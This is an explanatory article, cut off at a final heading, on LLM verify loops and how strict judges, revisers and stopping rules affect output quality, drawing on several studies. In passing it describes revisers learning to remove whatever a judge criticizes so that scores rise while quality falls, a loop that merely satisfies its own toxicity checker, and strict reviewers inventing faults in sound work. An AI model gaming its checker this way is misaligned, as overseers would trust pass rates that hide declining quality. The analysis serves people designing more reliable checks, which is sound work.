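# Self-refinement, LLM judges and the case for adversarial defaults in verify loops

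## What a verify loop is and what its default settings decide

A verify loop checks and improves the output of a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model produces a piece of work and a model judges it. If the judge rejects the work, a model revises it and the judge checks it again. The loop ends when the judge accepts the work or a limit on rounds is reached. Developers run verify loops on code, mathematical reasoning, plans for multi-step tasks and written reports, often with nobody reading the intermediate drafts.

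In the loop, a generator writes a draft, a judge grades it, and a reviser rewrites it using the judge's criticism. One model can play all three roles, which is called self-refinement and was made popular by a 2023 method, Self-Refine. Separate models, or separate copies of one model, can also divide the roles.

### One loop, step by step

Suppose a specification for a Python function has four requirements: return the median of a list of numbers; for a list of even length, return the mean of the two middle values; for an empty list, return `None`; leave the caller's list as it was. The generator writes this draft:

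```python
def median(xs):
    xs.sort()
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

The judge receives the specification and the draft. It rejects the draft with two criticisms. The function returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, where the specification asks for 2.5, and an empty list causes an error. The reviser adds a branch for each case. In the second round, the judge works through half a dozen inputs, gets the right number every time, and accepts the draft. The loop then stops and delivers the function.

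The function is still wrong because `xs.sort()` reorders the caller's list, which the fourth requirement forbids. A judge that only compares returned values won't detect this.

A stricter judge might have caught the error, and the reviser would then have fixed the function by sorting a copy of the list. But suppose the strict judge then objects that the corrected function fails on a list containing text. Under the specification, the list contains only numbers, so the objection is irrelevant. The reviser acts on it anyway and adds a filter that keeps only integers, so the function now returns 5 as the median of 1, 2.5 and 9 instead of 2.5. If the judge accepts that version, the loop will have replaced correct code with incorrect code and approved it.

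*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) opens its analysis with this same sequence of a false rejection, a harmful repair and a false acceptance. It describes the whole loop with four probabilities. The judge has a false acceptance rate *f*, the share of invalid work it accepts, and a false rejection rate *r*, the share of valid work it rejects. The reviser has a repair rate α, the chance that a revision makes invalid work valid, and a damage rate β, the chance that a revision makes valid work invalid. Whether the work is valid is normally unknown while the loop runs, so the stopping rule can use only the judge's verdicts.

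A verify loop also needs a rule for what happens if the judge never accepts the work. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for a verify loop on the company's Claude platform, lists the possible results of a grading round, among them `satisfied`, `needs_revision`, `max_iterations_reached` and `failed`, which covers cases like a grading rubric that does not apply to the work. Of these four, only `needs_revision` starts another round. Some systems treat reaching the limit much like acceptance, even though the judge has not accepted the work. The procedure that Wu and colleagues propose commits to whatever version is current when the rounds run out. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a checking script can stop the agent from finishing, but after eight blocks in a row the agent finishes anyway, according to Anthropic's *best practices*.

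### How language models became judges

Researchers used to grade open-ended text either with people, who are slow and expensive, or with formulas that count the words a text shares with a reference answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made LLM judges respectable. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Six models answered the questions, and the answers were compared in pairs by several LLM judges and 58 people, mostly graduate students. On first-turn answers, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice.

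The same paper already described the main weaknesses of LLM judges. They favoured answers based on position. When shown two similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. They also favoured longer answers. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred a list padded with a rephrased copy of itself in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also seemed to favour their own answers, but there was too little data to be sure.

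Some of these findings no longer hold for newer judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, repeated the tests on five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and found almost no position bias. Three of the five preferred longer answers, and four strongly preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, also report that judges of 2026, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly change their verdicts when the answers swap places.

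In 2023, Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge pairs of model-generated answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, it passed an incorrect answer as correct. It did this even on a problem it could solve when asked separately, because the answer it was shown misled it. Failures fell to 6 when the same prompt also told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it wrote its own solution before seeing the answers and was then given that solution as a reference.

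So a judge can agree closely with human taste and still be poor at detecting errors, which a verify loop depends on. MT-Bench's headline figures also come from choices between two answers, while a loop mostly needs a yes or no on a single piece of work. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe yes/no verdicts as the usual trigger for a feedback cycle, with phrases such as "Modification needed." sending the work back for another round.

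### Two errors, and how accuracy hides one of them

A yes/no judge can go wrong in two ways.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is valid** | correct acceptance (1 − *r*) | false rejection (*r*) |
| **Work is invalid** | false acceptance (*f*) | correct rejection (1 − *f*) |

Each row adds up to 1, but you can't determine how a judge treats invalid work from how it treats valid work. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, averages the share of right verdicts in each row, weighted by how common valid and invalid work are. When most work is valid, accuracy mostly measures how the judge treats valid work.

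Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback that LLMs had written on 366 faulty student programs. Humans judged about 7.5% of the feedback invalid. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and rejected under 25% of the invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest, rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid. For 1,000 pieces of feedback, 75 of them invalid, we can compare Gemini with a typical judge, which accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback, and with a judge that accepts everything.

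| Judge | Valid work accepted (of 925) | Invalid work rejected (of 75) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber stamp | 925 | 0 | 92.5% | 50.0% |
| Typical judge | 888 | 19 | 90.7% | 60.5% |
| Strict judge | 775 | 40 | 81.5% | 68.7% |

The rubber-stamp judge has the highest accuracy. The typical judge scores above 90% but accepts 56 of the 75 bad pieces, and 6% of the work it accepts is still invalid, compared with 7.5% when there is no judge.

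Balanced accuracy, in the last column, is the plain average of the two correct rates, and it ranks the judges in the reverse order. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for choosing judges, along with an equivalent measure, Youden's *J*, which is 1 − *f* − *r* here. *J* is 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information and 1 for a perfect judge. In one of the paper's examples, from work at Meta with 83 rule violations among 1,000 items, choosing by accuracy favors a judge that missed 36 violations over one that missed 20.

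But balanced accuracy doesn't settle which judge belongs in a loop. Collot and colleagues want judges that can compare how often different models misbehave, and *J* suits that purpose because the difference a judge measures between two models is the true difference multiplied by *J*. For the owner of a loop, swapping the typical judge for the strict one catches 21 more bad pieces but also sends back 113 more good ones, more than five for every extra fault caught. Whether the swap is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fault does and on what the reviser does to good work that comes back.

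### The settings

The design of every verify loop settles at least five questions, whether or not anyone thought about them. Each answer remains the default until someone changes it.

| Setting | Permissive value | Adversarial value |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge is asked to do | Say whether the work looks right | Look for grounds to reject it |
| What happens when evidence is missing | Accept if plausible | Withhold acceptance |
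| How several verdicts combine | The majority decides | One rejection is enough |
| Whether the judge sees the author's reasoning | Yes | No, only the work and the criteria |
| Whether a revision replaces the old version | Automatically | Only if it is clearly better |

"Adversarial" here means seeking refutation, as in Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, where some agents try to refute what other agents have found. In much of machine learning, the word refers to attacks, such as inputs crafted to fool a model, which are unrelated to adversarial defaults.

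**The judge's task.** Calling a model a critic does not make it adversarial. verificationdesign.pages.dev's *Adversarial Frame*, an unsigned design guide from June 2026, describes a sample program whose "critic" is told to offer constructive feedback and to write APPROVE once the feedback has been addressed. The instructions don't require the critic to look for a failure before approving. According to the guide, instructions about tone ("be critical") are unlikely to help much either. It recommends that the rubric list what counts as proof, what does not, and which lookalikes to refuse, such as a press release when the task called for an annual report. The guide argues from design and reports no measurements of its own.

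**Missing evidence.** The same guide scores a requirement as failed unless admissible evidence supports it. A blog post, *ask your ai to refute you not to review you* (2026), recommends a third value, "unresolved", for cases such as a test that could not run because its setup failed. That seems right to me only as bookkeeping for the loop's owner, who still has to decide whether unresolved work ships.

 

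The label means that nobody knows, but the loop still needs a rule for what to do next. Such gaps are common. In the study by Jain and colleagues, 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. Requiring ten "valid" votes out of 14 to accept the work counted every gap against it, while requiring four "invalid" votes to reject the work counted every gap in its favour. Jain and colleagues regard the two rules as conceptually equivalent, yet the gaps alone made the first less accurate, because so little of the feedback being judged was invalid.

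**Several verdicts.** Under an any-reject rule, a single negative judgment sends the work back. The judgments can come from several judges or from several criteria. In March 2026 Anthropic published an engineer's account of a loop for building web applications. Each criterion had its own threshold, and a score below any threshold failed that stage of the build. If five independent judgments each have *f* = 75% and *r* = 4%, the any-reject rule lowers false acceptance to 24% but raises false rejection to 18%. False acceptance falls less if the judges share blind spots.

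A judge that reads the generator's reasoning may follow it to the same mistake. Anthropic's *Outcomes* describes a grader that works in its own context window, so it cannot see that reasoning. This removes one source of influence, but the grader still sees the work itself, and in the MT-Bench mathematics trials a wrong answer was enough to mislead GPT-4.

**Replacement.** Later versions are not always better. The engineer at Anthropic regularly preferred a middle version of a web design to the last one. Wu and colleagues offer a fallback that keeps the existing version unless the new one wins the judge's votes by a sufficient margin. Unlike the other four settings, this one puts the burden of proof on the revision, which protects good work from a judge that rejects too readily.

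### The claim and the main objection

The claim to be tested is that a verify loop should look for reasons to reject by default. The case rests partly on the leniency of judges and partly on the structure of the loop. A false acceptance ends the loop and lets the fault through, whereas a false rejection leads to another round, in which the judge may still accept. Even the verificationdesign.pages.dev guide recommends the adversarial setting only where false approvals do more harm than false rejections. It advises against the setting where strict rules of evidence would reject too many acceptable answers, or where a direct comparison or a runnable test can decide the matter.

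The main objection is that strict judges invent faults. Anthropic recommends an adversarial review step to users of Claude Code, but warns in the same passage that a reviewer told to find gaps "will usually report some, even when the work is sound". Users who chase every finding end up with needless layers of code and tests for cases that cannot occur. Anthropic advises having the reviewer flag only gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements. *ask your ai to refute you not to review you* adds a second check, in which another reviewer tests each reported fault independently and proposes a repair only if the fault is real.

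The dispute is about how a stricter instruction changes the two error rates. If it makes the judge check the work more carefully, *f* falls by more than *r* rises, and *J* goes up. If it only makes the judge reject work more often, *r* rises by as much as *f* falls, *J* stays the same, and the reviser receives more complaints about work that has nothing wrong with it.

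## What a mathematical model of the loop predicts

The model by Wu and colleagues has four rates, *f* and *r* for the judge and α and β for the reviser. These are enough to work out when a stricter judge improves a verify loop's output and when it makes the output worse. A fifth number, *q*, is the share of drafts that are valid.

### Revising everything

In the simplest case the loop ignores the judge's verdicts and revises every draft in every round. A share 1 − β of the valid drafts stays valid and a share α of the invalid ones becomes valid, so the next round starts with

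*q*′ = *q*(1 − β) + (1 − *q*)α.

The share of valid drafts stops changing when the reviser breaks as many drafts as it fixes, which happens at *q* = α/(α + β). Each round multiplies the distance from this fixed point by 1 − α − β. A reviser with α = 0.4 and β = 0.2 has a fixed point of 0.667. If 60% of the first drafts are valid, the share rises to 64% after one round and 65.6% after two. If 90% are valid, it falls to 76% and then to 70.4%. Whether this reviser helps therefore depends on how many of the first drafts are valid, and in both cases the share approaches 66.7% with more rounds.

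Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, had already derived this curve for models that revise their own answers with no judge. They tested it on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, and eight datasets. They measured the rates in one round of revision and used them to predict the next rounds. Over five rounds, accuracy followed the predicted curve closely and never rose above the ceiling. When they added a perfect verifier that protected every right answer, β became 0 and accuracy climbed towards 100%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, reached the same fixed point and apply it to each question separately. Their system revises only if the estimated chance that the first answer is right is below the fixed point, with an allowance for error.

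The model's weak point is its assumption that the rates stay constant. In an ordinary loop on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, Wu and colleagues saw the repair rate of a small 2024 model, Qwen2.5-3B, drop from 0.415 in the first round to 0.032 in the fifth, probably because the easy errors were fixed first. If the first-round rates had held, the valid share would have been about 94% after five rounds, but it reached 87.5%. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) also reports that the gain in information falls to almost nothing after the first revision. The fixed point is therefore a better guide to whether a revision will improve or worsen the work than to how much many revisions will change it.

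### How often revisions repair and damage work

Wu and colleagues measured damage rates as high as 0.94, meaning that revision ruined nearly every valid solution. These rates come from a stress setting in which they deliberately gave the reviser a copy of the problem with altered numbers or conditions, while the judge saw the original. A reviser that solves the altered problem correctly will replace right answers with wrong ones.

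In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured the rates without sabotage by having 29 open-weight models revise their answers with no outside feedback. In six representative cases, 1.4% to 19.1% of right answers became wrong, and 20.7% to 48.1% of wrong answers became right. The table shows three of these cases alongside three from Wu and colleagues. BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions about short texts.

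| Source | Model and task | *q* | α | β | Fixed point | Change after one revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K, intact problem | 0.740 | 0.423 | 0.020 | 0.95 | +9.5 points |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K, altered problem | 0.700 | 0.320 | 0.786 | 0.29 | −45.4 points |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K, altered problem | 0.803 | 0.051 | 0.938 | 0.05 | −74.3 points |
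| Zhang | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.174 | 0.350 | 0.191 | 0.65 | +25.5 points |
| Zhang | Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 0.893 | 0.350 | 0.054 | 0.87 | −1.1 points |
| Zhang | Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 0.858 | 0.207 | 0.014 | 0.94 | +1.7 points |

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) states that revision helps only if α/β exceeds *q*/(1 − *q*), where α is the share of wrong answers repaired, β is the share of right answers damaged, and *q* is the share of answers that were right before revision. The repair rate must therefore be more than 3 times the damage rate when 75% of answers start out right, and more than 19 times when 95% do. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B repaired a larger share of its errors than Olmo did but still lost accuracy. It started with 89% of its answers right and damaged 5.4% of them, so its repair rate had to exceed 8.4 times its damage rate but was only 6.4 times as high.

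Most of these models date from 2024. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) finds that self-correction raised scores on every benchmark when results were pooled across models. One of the exceptions was Claude Haiku 4.5, which got worse at the word game Codenames, where it changed its first clue in about 99% of turns.

### When to stop

Wu and colleagues use the fixed point, α/(α + β), as a stopping threshold. In each round the judge votes eight times on the current draft, and Bayes' rule converts the votes into a probability that the draft is valid. The loop revises while that probability is below the threshold and stops once it is above. The judge's error rates affect the probability estimate but not the threshold, which depends only on what the reviser is likely to do to the draft. With the intact reviser in the first row of the table, the loop should continue until the probability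 reaches 95%. With the sabotaged reviser in the second row, it should stop once the probability reaches 29%.

The same authors compared this rule with three alternatives on GSM8K. The figures are the share of tasks that ended with a valid answer.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-3B, intact | Qwen2.5-3B, sabotaged | Llama-3-8B, sabotaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never revise | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.803 |
| Revise five times regardless | 0.875 | 0.116 | 0.057 |
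| Stopping rule | 0.845 | 0.722 | 0.223 |
| Keep the old version unless clearly beaten | 0.810 | 0.742 | 0.793 |

Wu and colleagues' headline result is a gain of 60.6 points, from 0.116 to 0.722, in the middle column. Most of that gain measures the harm done by five forced revisions with a sabotaged reviser. The stopping rule scored 2.2 points higher than never revising, which is within the margin of error. Stopping when most of the eight votes accepted the draft scored 0.690. They also show that forced revision still ruins the work when the judge is excellent (*J* = 0.805), but forced revision changes drafts even after the judge accepts them, so the judge's accuracy can't prevent the damage.

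The stopping rule failed badly with Llama-3-8B, whose verdicts carried almost no information (*J* = 0.03). The calibration procedure estimated the judge's false rejection rate at 8% when it was 61%, so the loop treated rejections of valid drafts as correct and kept revising. The last rule in the table needs no such estimates and replaces the old version only if the new one gets at least five more of the eight votes than the old one. This kept the results close to those of never revising, but lost about half the available gain when the reviser was good.

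### Revising only what the judge rejects

A normal verify loop revises only rejected drafts. Invalid drafts make up 1 − *q* of the total; the judge rejects a share 1 − *f* of them, and the reviser repairs a share α of those. Valid drafts make up *q*; the judge rejects a share *r*, and the reviser damages a share β of those. One round of revision therefore changes the valid share by

(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)α − *qr*β.

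The figures below use made-up but plausible rates. Suppose 60% of first drafts are valid. A lenient judge has *f* = 0.75 and *r* = 0.04, and a strict one has *f* = 0.20 and *r* = 0.20. A good reviser has α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, and a poor one has α = 0.1 and β = 0.5. In the last column, the loop runs for up to five revisions with the same rates throughout. It stops at the first acceptance and delivers the current version if the judge never accepts.

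| Reviser | Judge | Valid after one revision | Valid after up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Lenient | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Good | Strict | 0.704 | 0.821 |
| Poor | Lenient | 0.598 | 0.601 |
| Poor | Strict | 0.572 | 0.630 |

The strict judge is clearly better when the reviser is good. But a single revision by a poor reviser under the strict judge leaves the work worse than it started, because the loop sends back a fifth of the good drafts and the reviser ruins half of those.

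The strict judge in this example is also the better judge: its *J* is 0.60, against 0.21 for the lenient one. To separate strictness from skill, compare what a stricter setting gains with what it costs. It raises the valid share after one revision if

(fall in *f*) / (rise in *r*) > *q*β / ((1 − *q*)α).

For an instruction that only makes the judge reject more, *f* falls by as much as *r* rises, so the left side is 1. The condition then becomes *q* < α/(α + β), which is the same condition under which revising everything helps. An instruction that makes the judge check more carefully can help even when revising everything would not. In the illustration, *f* falls 3.4 times as much as *r* rises, which is more than the 0.75 needed with the good reviser but less than the 7.5 needed with the poor one.

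The quality of the first drafts matters as much as the reviser. If 90% of them are valid, the required ratio for the good reviser rises to 4.5. The strict judge now lowers the valid share to 0.896, while the lenient one raises it to 0.903. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the strictest judge sent back more than five extra good pieces for each extra fault it caught, compared with a typical judge. Choosing the strictest judge would therefore raise the valid share after one revision only if the reviser's repair rate were more than five times its damage rate. Five of Zhang's six representative cases meet that requirement, though they involve other tasks.

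Further rounds favor the strict judge. With the poor reviser, it overtakes the lenient judge at the third revision because only rejected work is revised again. But this requires the reviser to keep repairing work in later rounds. If α drops to zero after the first revision and β stays at 0.5, the valid share under the strict judge falls to about 0.56 and never recovers. The repair rate fell quickly in Wu and colleagues' ordinary loop, so the one-revision column is probably the safer guide for weak revisers.

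The formula also makes the doubtful assumption that a reviser treats a valid draft the same way whatever criticism comes with it. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28. When the same request included extra material written by another model, it broke 100. A false criticism is also extra material, and it gives the reviser a reason to change something, so β may be higher for wrongly rejected drafts than a test without criticism would suggest.

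### Starting again instead of revising

A loop can also throw a rejected draft away and generate a new one. Damage to a particular draft then no longer matters, and the judge's false acceptances set the limit. Among accepted drafts, the valid share is

*q*(1 − *r*) / (*q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*f*).

Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the chance of delivering a valid answer on a given task equals this share multiplied by the chance that the judge accepts at least one draft. More attempts raise only the second factor, so the share is a ceiling on the chance of delivering a valid answer. With *q* = 0.6, the ceiling is 0.658 under the lenient judge in the illustration and 0.857 under the strict one. False rejections make extra attempts necessary and lower the ceiling a little.

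Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes the loop less effective. Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. On such problems, another attempt mostly gives the judge another wrong answer that it might accept.

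In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models of that period, such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, write programs until one passed a limited set of tests, then checked that program against a much larger set. When they subtracted a penalty for the harm done by each faulty program that got through, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computing. For weak models and high penalties, it could be zero.

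How strict the judge should be also depends on how many attempts are left. Iyengar examined an LLM judge of software patches on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues. With a single attempt per issue, filtering patches through the judge lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because no attempt was left to replace a wrongly rejected patch. The best plan used no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. The illustration shows the same pattern, since the strict judge with a poor reviser made results worse with one round but better with five.

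### When the pass rate misleads

The owner of a loop can normally see only the pass rate, the share of drafts that the judge accepts. It combines correct and false acceptances:

*q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*f* = *f* + (1 − *f* − *r*)*q*.

The coefficient of *q* is *J*, which is positive for a judge that does better than chance. With a positive *J*, and as long as *f* and *r* stay fixed, the pass rate can rise only if quality rises too. Wu and colleagues list a low *J* among the reasons a pass rate might climb while quality falls, but their own identity rules this out for any *J* above zero. A low positive *J* only makes the pass rate less sensitive to quality, so random variation can hide a decline.

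Pass rate and quality can move in opposite directions only if the judge's error rates change, but a small change is enough. With the lenient judge and *q* = 0.6, the pass rate is 87.6%. If *q* falls to 0.5 while *f* rises from 0.75 to 0.80, the pass rate increases to 88%.

Such drift is likely in a verify loop because the reviser works from the judge's criticism. It can learn to remove what the judge criticizes, whether or not the work improves, and in experiments judges' scores have risen while quality stayed the same or fell. Drift can also occur without this, because the false acceptance rate depends on the author as well as the judge. Iyengar ran programs by 17 models through a fixed set of tests, which passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. A capable author's errors are harder to detect. If revision removes the obvious faults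 first, the remaining invalid drafts will be those the judge tends to accept, and *f* will rise from round to round.

On one problem in Wu and colleagues' stress runs, a correct solution, with the answer 75 dollars, won four of eight votes and went back for revision. The sabotaged reviser returned a wrong solution, 40 dollars, which won six votes. Across these runs, 24% of the revisions that turned valid work invalid won a majority. If the eight votes had been independent, each with the judge's average false acceptance rate of 36%, only about 12% would have done so. Either the judge was more lenient on revised drafts, or its repeated votes on the same draft tended to agree.

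The identity applies when the judge re-evaluates every current draft in each round. Some systems instead report the share of tasks accepted so far, which cannot fall even if the drafts get worse.

### Requiring every check to pass

An any-reject rule makes a loop stricter without changing the judge's instructions. Suppose each check catches 30% of bad work and wrongly rejects 3% of good work. Bad work gets through five independent checks with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%, so together they catch 83%. Good work gets through with probability 0.97⁵, or 86%, so they reject 14% of it. *J* rises from 0.27 with one check to 0.69 with five. It peaks at 0.73 with eight checks and then declines, because most bad work has already been caught and each further check raises the false rejection rate more than the catch rate.

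All this assumes that the checks fail independently. Suppose that half of the bad work contains a fault that each check catches 60% of the time, and the other half contains a fault that no check catches. A single check still catches 30% of bad work on average, but five now catch only 49%, because the extra checks can only find more of the detectable faults. If false rejections remain independent, five checks still reject 14% of good work, and *J* is 0.35 instead of 0.69. In the extreme case, where every check repeats the first one's verdict, five checks perform exactly as well as one.

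Language models share blind spots. *Too Consistent to Detect*, by Tan, Sun and colleagues, describes "self-consistent errors", where a model gives the same wrong answer each time it is asked. Judges show a similar pattern. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight LLM judges on 11,015 wrong answers by Llama-3.1-70B to problems from MATH-500. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six judges. Replacing one judgment with the majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, but on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut it by a quarter.

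These figures are a stronger argument against majority voting than against the any-reject rule, which misses only the faults that every judge misses. If seven of eight judges accept a wrong answer, it passes a majority vote but fails under the any-reject rule. Still, the arithmetic for independent checks gives an upper limit on what extra checks of a given quality can catch. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in tests with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that extra votes caught more invalid mathematical solutions at first and then stopped helping, at every level of false rejection they allowed.

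### What a human reviewer has to read

In some loops the judge is a filter for a human expert, and rejected work is simply dropped. The expert reads every accepted candidate: *q*(1 − *r*) valid ones and (1 − *q*)*f* invalid ones, as shares of the total. Dividing by the valid share gives the number of candidates to read for each valid one kept:

1 + (1 − *q*)*f* / (*q*(1 − *r*)).

Nie and colleagues use this formula for research problems, where valid solutions are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are valid. With no judge, the expert reads 20 candidates per valid one. The lenient judge from the illustration reduces this to 15.8 and the strict one to 5.8. Compared with the lenient judge, the strict one saves the expert about 530 readings in total but keeps only 40 valid solutions instead of 48. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the value of a solution, which the formula does not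 include.

Nie and colleagues settle the trade-off in advance with an approach from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. They set the highest acceptable rate for one error, then make the other as small as possible. For scientific discovery they cap *r*, for example at 5%, and minimize *f*, because discarding a proof may mean losing a discovery. When a loop ships code nobody reads, there is reason to cap *f* and minimize *r* instead.

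An adversarial instruction passes this test only if it lowers *f* while keeping *r* under the cap. That is harder than catching more faults, which any judge can do by rejecting more work. Checking that *r* stays under the cap takes many examples known to be valid, because with only 20, a single false rejection already amounts to 5%.

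## Experiments that run the whole loop

A verify loop can improve work because its critique is useful, because an external check supplies information the model lacks, because the loop gets several attempts, or because it stops at the right time. Most experiments on whole loops change two or three of these at once, so the overall gain doesn't show where the improvement came from. The best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their scores are out of date. But several of them also removed one part of the loop at a time, and those comparisons are still useful.

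### Self-Refine and the value of a critique

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a single model write a draft, then give feedback on it and rewrite it for up to four rounds. The examples in the feedback prompt pointed to a particular phrase or line and proposed a concrete change. Averaged across seven tasks, scores rose by 13.5 points for GPT-3.5, 17.7 for ChatGPT and 25 for GPT-4, or about 20 points overall. The table gives the scores for GPT-4.

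| Task | GPT-4 alone | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue response | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Sentiment reversal | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Constrained generation (use 20 to 30 given concepts) | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Code readability | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Acronym generation | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Code optimization | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The average mixes different kinds of score. In the dialogue comparisons, the refined response won 74.6% of the time and the original won the rest, so the two figures add up to 100. That 49-point margin isn't comparable to solving 49% more problems.

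In mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, none of the three models gained more than 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases, though it had solved only about 75% of the problems. Even if every complaint in the other 6% was justified, it accepted at least three quarters of its own wrong answers. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points. So the model could fix some of its errors, but it approved too many of them when judging its own work.

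On other tasks, the content of the feedback mattered. In sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. The effect was smaller in code optimization, where the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 cases in which the loop failed to improve the draft. The feedback proposed the wrong fix in 61% of them and gave the wrong location for the error in 33%. The reviser misapplied good feedback in only 6%.

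Extra attempts don't seem to explain the gains on tasks scored by preference. When ChatGPT produced four unrefined outputs for the same request, people preferred the refined output to all four.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that one of the larger gains came at least partly from an unclear first prompt. In constrained generation, Self-Refine had raised ChatGPT's score from 44 to 67. The prompt for the first draft did not clearly ask the model to use all the concepts, but the feedback prompt asked it to look for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, a version of the same model scored 81.8 without revision, and adding the self-refinement loop lowered the score to 75.1.

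### Feedback from outside the model

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) let a model retry a task after each failure, with a written note on what had gone wrong. The failure signal often came from outside the model. On HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the loop compared each answer with the correct one. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the game signalled when a task was complete, and a simple rule detected when the agent was repeating itself. With that rule and 12 rounds of trials, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks.

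For programming, GPT-4 wrote up to six tests of its own and the loop ran them. This raised the share of problems solved from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, but the share fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. The quality of the tests probably explains the difference. Of the programs that passed GPT-4's tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP. Of the MBPP programs that failed the tests, 59% were correct.

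Shinn and colleagues argue for an adversarial default on the grounds that a false rejection is better than a false acceptance, since the agent may notice that a test is wrong and leave the program alone. This argument depends on the reviser being able to recognize a bad criticism.

They then removed parts of the loop, using the 50 hardest HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with the full method. With written reflections but no tests, it solved 52%, because it had no signal that a program was finished and kept editing programs that already worked. With tests but no reflections, it stayed at 60%. Both the external check and the critique seem to have been necessary, although each eight-point difference is only four problems.

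In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had the model check factual answers with Google and mathematics with a Python interpreter. The loop ran for up to three rounds on factual questions and four on mathematics, and stopped early when the answer no longer changed. The table shows the percentage of ChatGPT's answers that were correct. The factual row averages three sets of questions, and TabMWP is a set of mathematics problems about tables. In the last column, the loop revised only answers that the researchers knew to be wrong.

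| Task | First answer | Revised without tool | Revised with tool | With tool, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 52.5 | 53.9 | 59.1 | 64.9 |
| GSM8K | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 83.9 |
| TabMWP | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 94.0 |

Gou and colleagues conclude that external feedback is crucial. Their figures support this for factual questions, where ChatGPT gained 6.7 points with the search engine and 1.5 without it. In mathematics, though, ChatGPT got most of its gain without the interpreter. The older text-davinci-003 did depend on the interpreter on GSM8K, gaining 2.1 points with it and losing 1.8 without it.

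The last column isolates the gain from knowing when to leave an answer unchanged. That gain is between 5 and 6 points in every row, as much as the search engine added to the factual answers.

CRITIC's third task was to make text less toxic. A scoring service named Perspective supplied the criticism, and the loop ended when Perspective rated the text's toxicity below 10%. The measured risk of toxic output from ChatGPT fell from 19.2% to 4.0%, but those measurements also came from Perspective. The result shows that a loop can satisfy its own checker. Showing that readers would find the text less offensive would require a second measure.

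### Who decides when to stop

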